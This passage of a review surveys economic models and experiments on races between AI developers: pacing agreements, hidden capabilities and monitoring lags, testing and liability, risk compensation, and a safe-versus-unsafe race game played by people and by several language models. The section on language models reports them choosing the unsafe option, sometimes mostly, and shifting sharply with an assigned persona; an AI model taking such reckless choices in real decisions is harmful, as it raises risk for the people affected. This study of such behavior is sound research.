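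Restraint is harder to achieve when one firm has a large lead. By the same arithmetic, a leader that is more than about 0.29 ahead, the gap at which it earns 2.4 times its follower's profit, does better by racing forever than by slowing down at once and letting the follower catch up.

Firms that start level may also end up with unequal capabilities. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model by the same economists, stopping is permanent and risk comes only from further development. When the firms can see each other perfectly, either both stop at the same moment or one stops first and the other goes somewhat further, keeping its lead for good. The firm that stops first accepts second place because stopping early leads the other to stop sooner than it otherwise would. In the paper's worked examples, the firms stop at the same time when market share depends weakly on relative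 capability, and at different times when it depends strongly.

### Restraint that a rival can't see

These results assume that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. In the version of the model with hidden internal capabilities, a firm deploys a new capability after a fixed lag, L. Its rival can't see the capability until then, and the capability's profits and risks begin at the same time.

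A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can now race unseen for a time L. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm is (1 − g)L ahead, and it keeps that lead. Suppose the disaster rate is a constant 0.9 above the safety level and the other values are as before. Breaking the agreement is then profitable if L is longer than about 0.61 units of time. A firm that races unseen for that long gets about 0.30 ahead and earns two and a half times its rival's profit.

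Pacing can't last when h is below the bottom cutoff, however short the lag. When h is above the top cutoff, pacing survives any lag, because a firm wouldn't want to race even if nobody could see it. Between the cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough, so monitoring matters. A resident outside evaluator such as METR could help there by reporting on internal models before release.

Slow news hurts an honest firm too. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops has to wait for its rival to notice, and in the meantime the rival pulls ahead and the risk of disaster continues. If the rival takes long enough to notice, no firm wants to stop first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. That equilibrium doesn't exist when firms observe each other perfectly.

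Trust matters as well as visibility. *Racing to Ruin* also models the case where each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. When the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When it is moderate, the firms may either stop immediately or never stop. When it is weak, two reasonable firms are very unlikely to race forever.

At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can discourage a firm from stopping, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped has a reason to free ride by letting the rival stop first. If detection is faster still, this problem disappears, because each firm can count on its rival to respond quickly when it stops.

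Monitoring may also have to improve over time for an agreement to last. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause together while their stocks of computer chips keep growing. The more chips a country has, the faster a secret project could reach the frozen frontier. For a country that starts six months behind, such a project would take 12 months at the start of the pause but 5.74 months two years later, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed.

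In Gan's worked example, both countries want to keep paying for enough monitoring for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. These durations are illustrative because the inputs come from a scenario, but any pause that doesn't restrict chip purchases would tend to weaken in the same way. Tan finds a similar weakness in verification, which slows the race during development but becomes destabilizing near the end, when a final dash could decide the outcome.

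### Knowing a rival's strength and knowing its conduct

An older, widely cited model seems to support the opposite advice about secrecy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal article 2016) concludes that AI teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities.

In the model, teams compete once for a single prize. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The winner's precaution level is the probability that its AI works safely. If it doesn't, there is a disaster. The enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

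In an example with two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own, because both take full precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risk. If both capabilities are public, the risk is 42%. In that case, the stronger team always wins, and it cuts its precautions just enough that the weaker team won't try to overtake it. A team that is 0.2 ahead chooses a precaution level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A team that is at least 1 ahead takes no risk.

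Public information is sometimes safer than private information, even in this model. With e and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when both teams know both capabilities. The risk is lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows either capability, but developers can hardly be ignorant of their own AI systems.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relax the assumption that the top score always wins by letting luck affect the outcome. Publishing capabilities can reveal that rivals are far apart, so they compete less, or that they are close, so they cut precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

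Armstrong and colleagues disagree with Fudenberg and Koh mostly about what firms learn and can do afterwards. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team learns how strong its rival is and makes one choice, so no team can reward restraint or respond to a breach. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm learns how its rival is behaving and can respond. *Racing to Ruin* makes the same distinction, noting that questions of observing a rival don't arise in a race with a single move.

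An evaluator's report may reveal, for instance, both that a rival has kept its promise and that it is only a month behind. Knowing that the rival is so close would be dangerous in a contest for one decisive prize, but it seems less dangerous in today's market, where the top position changes hands often and many customers use several models. Disclosure therefore probably supports restraint among commercial developers more than it undermines it. That could change if they came to believe that the next model would settle the contest.

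### More rivals, and one that commits to caution

Most of these models have two firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow more, and let each divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and there is a greater risk of disaster if someone reaches AGI.

In Armstrong and colleagues' example with e = 1, μ = 2 and no information, going from two teams to five lowers each team's precautions from 1 to 0.4 and raises the risk of disaster from zero to 60%. Their simplest case suggests that this happens partly because a team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins, and each team wins one time in five when there are five teams, compared with one time in two when there are two.

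In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, enough competitors can also push firms into something like Tan's "suicide region", where they race for a prize they expect to be worth less than nothing. In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Wioletta Dziuda gives much the same reason as Tan, which is that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race.

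But in the same model, if one firm can credibly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A calculation that holds rivals' behavior fixed would then overstate what a cautious firm loses. The commitment must be credible because rivals have no reason to slow down if the firm can quietly reverse it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to examine how much rivals would slow down in a race between three labs. Each lab starts with half its computing power in capability research, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. The assumed risk of catastrophe is very high, at 75% if all three race.

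If one lab cuts its research share to 10%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 46%. By Gan's formulas, the cautious lab finishes almost ten months after them, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 19%. But its expected payoff hardly changes, because the risk that all three labs lose everything falls from 75% to 68%. If the starting risk were lower, the lab would gain less from caution.

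If the lab nearly stops its research, its rivals cut theirs to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, but the lab's chance of winning drops to about 1%. When all three labs nearly stop, the risk falls to 6% and each keeps its one-in-three chance. A lab that acts alone gives up almost all of its chance of winning and achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction that all three achieve together.

Gan also finds that when one lab holds back slightly, its rivals may speed up. With three labs, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each lab would have anyway, and in Gan's main example it is exactly three times. So a cautious lab may well slow its rivals, but it can't rely on doing so.

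Sharing research would also weaken the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model all of them would slow to the pace they would choose together. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, and it would also give the findings to developers outside the group.

### Outsiders that never join

An outsider that doesn't hold back, such as a foreign company or a maker of open models, gains on all the firms in an agreement, even if their ranking among themselves stays the same. How quickly it gains depends on how much of its progress comes from its own work rather than theirs.

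In Gan's two-country model, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader's discoveries. Copying closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks. A follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from copying and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely.

The assumed six-month lag is within the range of current estimates. With Gan's other inputs unchanged, a follower four months behind (Epoch AI's average for open models) would need about 10 months to catch up, and one twelve months behind (the top of Amodei's range for Chinese models) would need about 15 months.

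In Gan's model, firms appear to lose less of their lead during a short joint delay than they would if an outsider kept up a steady pace. An outsider four months behind would close only about a fifth of the gap in six weeks and two thirds in six months. At a steady pace, it would close a third in six weeks and all of it in six months.

An outsider with strong research of its own would catch up much faster. Gan finds that a follower six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. Two companies that are both six months behind may depend on the leaders to very different degrees, and published lags don't show this difference. Only a slowdown by the leaders would reveal it.

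An outsider that will never cooperate also changes the leaders' incentives. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, it is a rival that always races, so a leader facing it slows down only if the disaster rate is above the top cutoff. Below that, the members would need some reason to expect the outsider to hold back once it had caught up. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that restraint is stable if the expected harm is large enough, but it assumes that both countries see the same risks. An outsider that thinks the danger is slight has less reason to join, even if it would suffer from a disaster as much as anyone else.

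An outsider can also be dangerous before it catches up, if it deploys a risky system to make up for being behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a lagging state does this. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. In those cases, firms that delay together lose part of their lead but stay ahead, as long as they end the delay before the outsider catches up.

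## What a firm gains from managing risk better

A firm that manages risk better than its rivals may have fewer failures, finish its safety work sooner, charge more to customers who want reliability, and spend less on lawsuits and insurance. Only some of these gains give it a reason to wait, and others make immediate release more attractive.

The single-firm version of Choi and colleagues' model helps separate them. A firm without rivals can't lose market share, so it loses only one period's sales by waiting. As before, λ is the probability that the system is unsafe, L is what the firm pays if the system causes a disaster, β is the share of unsafe systems that a test catches, and δ is the weight of period two.

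### When a test is worth the wait

A firm that releases at once sells in both periods if its system is safe, and pays L if it isn't. Its expected profit is

(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL.

A firm that tests first gives up its sales in period one but avoids the disasters that the test catches:

δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L].

If both options are profitable, releasing at once is better only when

λ < 1/(1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L).

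With the earlier values of λ = 0.4, L = 2 and δ = 1, the threshold is 0.417 if the test catches 70% of unsafe systems. The risk is below that, so the firm skips the test. If the test catches 80%, the threshold falls to 0.385, which is below the risk, so the firm tests first. The firm's choice changes when the test catches 75% of unsafe systems.

Skipping the test can make sense even though the firm expects to lose money in period one, because in this model releasing a system shows for certain whether it is safe. If the system survives period one, the firm can sell it in period two without risk, whereas a firm that relied on a weak test would still be unsure whether its system was safe.

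Improving a weak test may therefore change nothing. This firm earns nothing by raising the share of unsafe systems its test catches from 50% to 70%, because it wouldn't run either test. Above 75%, each further ten percentage points is worth 8% of the profit from selling a safe system for one period. When the two periods count equally, a test that catches fewer than half of unsafe systems is useless to the firm whatever the risk and the liability (the general cutoff is δ/(1 + δ)). A developer that builds up its evaluations from scratch therefore has to pay for the early improvements before it gets any return. The public gains a lot when the firm starts testing, since the chance of a disaster drops from 40% to 10%.

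Whether a firm gains by testing before release also depends on the kind of harm. Suppose period two is ten times as long as the test. If harm builds up with use, waiting for the test is worthwhile only if it catches at least 97.5% of unsafe systems, because a short period on the market would reveal the problem before it did much damage. If the harm is a single disaster that costs the same whenever it happens, an untested release loses money, and the firm will test first as long as the test catches more than a quarter of unsafe systems.

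### Which gains favour waiting

The table gives the expected profit from each choice, with δ = 1. It starts with the firm whose test catches 70% and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Test first | Release at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Test catches 80% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Safer design cuts the risk from 40% to 30% | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Test takes half as long | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Customers pay 10% more for a tested system | 0.42 | 0.40 |
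| Liability is 25% lower for tested systems | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Liability is 25% lower for all systems | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Reducing failures can lead the firm either to wait or to release immediately, depending on how it reduces them. A better test makes waiting more valuable, but a safer design makes the test less necessary and, in this case, doubles the value of releasing immediately.

Finishing the safety work sooner reduces what a firm loses by delaying, by a surprising amount. This firm would gain more from halving the length of the test than from making the test perfect. A perfect test would bring the value of testing first to only 0.60.

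Customers who will pay extra for a tested system also give a firm a reason to wait, provided they can tell which systems the developer has tested. They may instead trust whichever system has been in use for a while without trouble. Choi and colleagues note that the first-mover advantage in their paper can be read partly as a premium for a safe technology. In that case, demand for reliability rewards the firm that released first and happened to avoid problems.

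Lower legal or insurance costs favour delaying release only if a firm must test to get them. A discount that firms get whether or not they test helps immediate release most, because that is the riskier choice. To encourage caution, an insurer would have to consider how a developer tests as well as its claims record.

Competition can eliminate the return on testing. Even when a perfect test is available, two rivals can end up in a race to the bottom in which neither runs it, so the test's quality has no effect on their profits. A better test only increases the profit they could have made if both had waited.

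### How much of the harm a firm should pay for

The liability that gives a single firm the same reasons to wait as the public is

L = D/(1 + C),

where D is the total harm from a disaster and C is the benefit to customers for each unit of the firm's profit. If C is 3, the firm receives a quarter of the benefit from a safe system, so it should pay a quarter of the harm from an unsafe one. A disaster that does 8 units of harm then calls for a liability of 2, as in the example.

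Making the firm pay all 8 would be too much. A firm whose test catches 80% of unsafe systems would then abandon this system, even though releasing it after a clean test would bring the public an expected net benefit of 1.76.

If the disaster did 80 units of harm, the right liability would be 20. The firm could then profit only if it tested first and its test caught more than 92.5% of unsafe systems. High liability therefore makes good testing very valuable, but only to a firm with enough assets to pay it. With two firms, the same rule aligns their joint interest with the public's, but it doesn't stop them from racing each other.

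### When the loss falls on the reckless firm

The threat of ruin may not be enough to make firms careful. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race for one large prize. A safe firm moves at speed 1 and pays a small amount for precautions. An unsafe firm moves faster, at speed s, but may lose everything it has gained in a disaster. Over time, firms copy whichever approach has earned more.

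Suppose s is 1.5, the prize is large enough to make all other income unimportant, and two safe firms competing with each other get a payoff of 1 each. A safe firm facing an unsafe rival gets about 0, because the rival finishes first. If r is the risk of disaster, an unsafe firm gets 3(1 − r) against a safe rival and 1.5(1 − r) against an unsafe one.

Two unsafe firms do worse than two safe ones once r, the risk that an unsafe firm loses everything, exceeds 0.33 (1 − 1/s). But a firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe does better by being unsafe until r reaches about 0.78 (1 − 1/(3s)). Between these cutoffs, all the firms would be better off if all were safe, yet unsafe development spreads, even when the risk is 75%. Above 0.78, safe development spreads without outside help.

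Speeding up safety work has a limited effect. Even if unsafe development were only 10% faster than safe development, unsafe firms would still spread at any risk between 0.09 and 0.70, because a small lead is enough to win the whole prize.

That result depends on the model's harsh assumption that a safe firm gets nothing from the prize even when its faster rival has a disaster. If the safe firm could instead carry on and win the prize alone, the upper cutoff would fall from 0.78 to about 0.54. The gain from caution therefore depends a good deal on whether a careful firm can take over a failed rival's customers. A disaster that turned customers or governments against the whole industry would leave it little to take over. And if the disaster hurts every firm equally, as in Tan's model, being careful alone gives no protection.

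Copying a rival's last move helps sustain cooperation in many repeated games but not in Han and colleagues' race model, where sanctions can help instead. A safe firm might report a rival's misconduct or refuse to share research with it, slowing both firms down. If the sanction is strong enough to halt the rival, safe development can spread throughout the zone between the cutoffs, even if the sanctioning firm stops too.

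Outside inspectors can have a similar effect. In *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), regulators slow down the unsafe firms they catch, and a high enough chance of getting caught makes firms choose safety. *Both Eyes Open* warns against paying private inspectors only for violations they find, because once good inspection deters violations, these inspectors earn little and have no reason to keep improving. It recommends paying them unless they miss something they should have found.

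### Safer methods, riskier systems

Faster safety research lets a firm advance further before it takes on extra risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that this favours restraint. Its example uses the earlier values for how progress affects profits and a constant disaster rate of 0.3 once a firm passes the safety level. Only racing can last if safety advances at half the top development speed. Either racing or pacing can last at 80% of the top speed, and only pacing can at 90%.

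But this assumes that the danger jumps as soon as the leading firm passes the safety level. If the danger rises gradually, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities, because racing firms then move ahead of the safety level so slowly that the danger stays small for a long time.

A firm can also use better safety methods to build riskier systems, an effect known as risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues in which firms trade safety against performance. After a safety breakthrough, a firm can build the same system at lower risk or a more capable one at the same risk as before. Competition pushes it towards the more capable system, which can cancel the whole safety gain.

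Firms keep the gain in safety if they are already so close to the limit of performance that going further would be too expensive. Firms that care little about safety are the most likely to be in that position, so safety research may do the most good when they use it. A more careful firm has held some performance back, and may use that performance after a small improvement in safety. In some versions of the model, a safety breakthrough raises the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice.

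The testing example shows that risk compensation can occur without a rival. Suppose the system has a 55% chance of being unsafe. A firm whose test catches half of unsafe systems never releases the system. If the test catches 80%, the firm releases the system whenever it passes, and the chance of a disaster rises from zero to 11%. With the benefits and harms from the liability example (C = 3 and D = 8), the public would still be better off, so more risk doesn't always mean that better testing has failed.

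The classic evidence for risk compensation comes from outside AI. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a 1975 finding by the economist Sam Peltzman that drivers became more aggressive after seat-belt laws, which offset part of the protection, and a 2004 study that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to rougher play. Findings about drivers and young athletes are weak evidence of how strongly a company would respond. Modeling Cooperation accepts that risk compensation usually removes only part of a safety gain. It expects a larger effect in AI because of competition, which is plausible, but it supports this only with a model.

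*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, argues that a safety measure could postpone an AI system's first failure until the system is powerful enough to do much more damage. In the same way, chalk that improves a climber's grip puts her in more danger if she is certain to fall, because she falls from a greater height. The argument works only if failure is certain. Safety work is worth doing if it can prevent the failure, or make it mild even when the system is powerful.

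Some safety work directly improves capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) notes that making a model more truthful may partly mean making it more accurate. A firm would welcome this, because customers pay for accuracy, which offsets some of the cost of the safety work. But such work also speeds up the race, so the paper recommends that researchers report how their methods affect general capabilities as well as safety.

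A careful firm's commercial success does not necessarily make the industry safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competing developers and finds that subsidizing a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can be harmful. Extra revenue might have similar effects, since it also pays for more research. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, and makes the outcome more or less dangerous depending on the size of the market.

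Regulation can also shift safety work from one firm to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the specialists that adapt a general AI system and the company that creates it. A weak safety standard for the specialists alone can reduce safety, probably because the creator leaves more of the work to them. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance, since each can then rely on the other to do its share of the safety work.

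### When an adopter's own controls set the limit

For adopters, managing risk better mostly means being able to use more AI. Sukwoong Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, shows how a more capable system can lead a company to deploy less AI until its controls improve. The company chooses how widely to deploy AI, a, and how much to spend on security, d. Its profit is

(θ + μ)a − a²/2 − [a/(a + d)]vaθ − d.

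Here θ is the system's capability, μ is how well the company has prepared its staff and processes, and v is how severe a security breach would be. The fraction a/(a + d) is the probability of a breach. The important assumption, expressed in the term vaθ, is that damage grows with capability. This happens because the company gives a more capable system more data and authority, so an attacker who takes control of it can do more, and not because the system is inherently more harmful.

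When vθ is above 1, the best security budget is a(√(vθ) − 1). Substituting this into the profit formula gives the best level of deployment:

a = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(vθ).

Greater capability raises deployment through θ and lowers it through the square root. If breaches are severe, the square root has the larger effect at first, so deployment initially falls as capability rises. The table gives the best level of deployment when μ is 2.

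| Capability (θ) | No security risk | Milder breaches (v = 1) | Severe breaches (v = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 10.00 | 5.34 | 3.00 |

When breaches are severe, a company that upgrades its AI from a capability of 0.5 to 2 reduces deployment by a third and loses more than half its profit. Given the choice, it would keep the old system until it could get one with a capability above 4.5. Halving the severity of breaches by limiting what the AI can reach would let the company deploy more than twice as much at a capability of 2.

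If many customers can't yet use a more capable model widely, a rival that releases one first will sell less of it during its head start, so a developer loses less by waiting. A developer that used the delay to make its model easier to contain might even sell more when it did release. But the effect disappears if customers can give a better model the same narrow access as the old one. Sukwoong Choi treats the link between capability and access as a condition that holds only in some companies.

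The surveys he cites support it only weakly. In a 2025 IBM report, 97% of organizations that reported AI-related security incidents lacked proper access controls for AI, but this doesn't show how many organizations without incidents also lacked them. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 22% of organizations applied their access controls consistently, so poor controls may be common everywhere. The Alliance also reported in 2026 that 74% of organizations give AI agents more privileges than necessary. That figure is more relevant, but it doesn't show that organizations give the most capable agents the most access.

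Surveys by consultancies and security companies have other problems. The sponsors often sell solutions to the problems they report, respondents judge their own companies, and a firm with good monitoring will discover incidents that a careless firm would miss. A company that says it values safety also may not be willing to pay more for it.

### What safety costs and earns in practice

A firm can measure what it gives up for safety more easily than what it gains. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of AI agents that might be slower because they explain their reasoning in a form people can read. It recommends measuring both the safety gain and the loss of performance on realistic tasks, and looking for designs that reduce the loss.

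The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so customers still got a large improvement. Part of the 9.5-point drop was intended, since Moonshot wanted the model to be less useful to attackers. The drop hurts Moonshot commercially only to the extent that customers such as security testers wanted the same skills.

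The change also didn't stop Kimi K3.1 Pro from competing. On December 3, it led open models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Its lead might have been larger without the change, but any loss was evidently tolerable. However, this was a change to training, so it is weak evidence of how much a long delay would hurt a firm's competitive position. Others may also be able to restore some of what Moonshot removed, because anyone can download and retrain the model.

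Customers seem to pay for more than benchmark scores. Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept heavy demand on OpenRouter although a cheaper rival beat it on a coding test. Reliability could be one reason, but so could habit or a better fit with existing software. Anthropic's weaker third quarter of 2026 followed problems with the quality of its models, which also fits the idea that customers punish unreliability. But both cases concern how well a product does its job. A model can write code dependably and still be dangerous in an attacker's hands, and the customer who benefits from the code may never bear that harm.

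The rewards for safety have apparently not removed the pressure to compromise on it, even at Anthropic, which has made safety part of its appeal to customers and staff. Choi and colleagues quote the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left the company in February 2026. Sharma wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", though this is one person's account.

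## Experiments with people, language models and firms

Researchers can study the pressure Sharma described by inventing a race and observing how people behave in it, or by changing what real firms know about their competitors. They use these methods because they cannot rerun a company's decisions with slower rivals.

### A race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. After each round, they saw each other's choice, earnings, risk and progress. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round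 would be the last.

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out that player's earnings from the race. Someone who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and someone who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

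The table shows a player's expected points under these rules when each player sticks to one choice throughout a race of average length (nine rounds).

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, a player earns more from Unsafe whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so the players face no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the rival's choice.

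Players could also mix their choices, which made racing more tempting than the table shows. Against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice won the whole prize by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback. Making it earned 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying Safe. In real markets, a firm with such a small lead would rarely win everything.

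### Two failed predictions

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. To measure that attitude, they had each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

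The results supported neither prediction. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants in 172 pairs, excluding the first round. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they would play.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison. However, 69% of the people in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, and the difference in choices is no longer significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics. The experiment therefore offers only weak evidence that people respond to the size of the risk.

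### Copying the rival

The best-known findings come from exploratory analyses of what predicts an Unsafe choice in a given round. The researchers chose these analyses after seeing that their predictions had failed. The table shows the main coefficients from three versions. A positive coefficient means that Unsafe becomes more likely, and p is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no real effect.

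| Predictor | Simple version | Version with interactions | Preregistered type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe last round | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | 0.065 (not significant) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Player chose Unsafe last round | 0.007 (not significant) | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |
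| Player chose Unsafe in round one | 0.207 (p < 0.1) | 0.217 (p < 0.1) | Not included |

These coefficients are in log odds, so the 0.607 in the first row means that a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. Someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then choose Unsafe about 65% of the time, compared with 57% for the coefficient of 0.282.

The estimate is smaller in the last column because that model allows each pair to have its own underlying rate of Unsafe play. Some of the apparent response to the rival may therefore be a lasting difference between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that each choice depends on everything before it, so the coefficients describe associations and don't isolate the effect of a single move.

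Still, in every version, people were more likely to choose Safe if their rival's last move had been Safe than if it had not. This fits the idea that many people will hold back if they see the other side holding back, as players should in a stag hunt.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the version with interactions, the −0.296 coefficient applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. In that case, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for a player one step behind than for a player who was level. Without the control for the first-round choice, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). For players who had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the combined coefficients imply that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Participants chose Safe only about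 42% of the time, so at most about four rounds in ten can have followed a round in which both players chose Safe.

The rules also gave players who were behind a good reason to choose Unsafe. It paid more in every round, helped them catch up, and carried no risk unless they won or tied. A real company can cause a disaster and have to pay for it even when it is behind, so its incentives may be quite different.

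Being behind can also make people try less hard. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, a 2025 laboratory experiment in which players paid for research, players made the most effort when tied and the least when behind. An earlier experiment, *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2014), found that stronger competition led tied firms to invest more in research and lagging firms to invest less, especially when little time remained. Catching up cost money in both experiments, whereas in Fernández Domingos and Han's race the faster option also paid better. Lagging AI developers may have to spend a lot on chips and may also be tempted to skip tests, so these experiments don't show whether reducing effort or skipping tests would be more common.

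### The same race with language models

In August 2026, a team that included both researchers had language models play the same race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself.

People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in those rounds. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

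The next table gives the Unsafe rate at each risk level for the five models with a published breakdown. The human figures exclude the first round. The last row uses the main settings of an evolutionary model by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players gradually copy whichever strategy earns more.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
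| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Evolutionary model | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |

The evolutionary model predicts that Unsafe play will almost disappear as risk rises from 60% to 90%, but people's behavior didn't change. The model fits the human results only with different settings, where players make many random choices and higher earnings hardly affect which strategy they copy.

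Averages can also obscure how players chose. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time overall, but almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at high risk. Under the payoffs above, this is the best strategy for two identical players who keep to one choice. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but its choices depended much less on the rival's last move than people's did.

Some of the models may not have understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a separate model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small and older. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22.2% of the time and an expected payoff only 16.7%. It never chose Unsafe when the instructions described a technology race, but did so up to about a third of the time when they put the same rules in other stories. The seven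 main models may well understand the game better, but the researchers didn't give them this test.

The models' choices also depended heavily on the character the researchers assigned them. A single sentence describing a model's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. By contrast, people's measured willingness to take risks made almost no difference to how they played.

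Risk-taking didn't rise steadily with the number of players either. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2% of the time with three players, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. Several of the economic models predict less caution as rivals are added, but these results are a poor test of that prediction because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players.

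### Advice for fictional managers

*GT-HarmBench*, the February 2026 benchmark that includes the fictional company NovaMind, has language models recommend an action to someone facing a dilemma. It contains 1,535 scenarios, which GPT-5.1 wrote from a database of AI risks. In each scenario, two copies of a model advise one side each on a single decision, without communicating.

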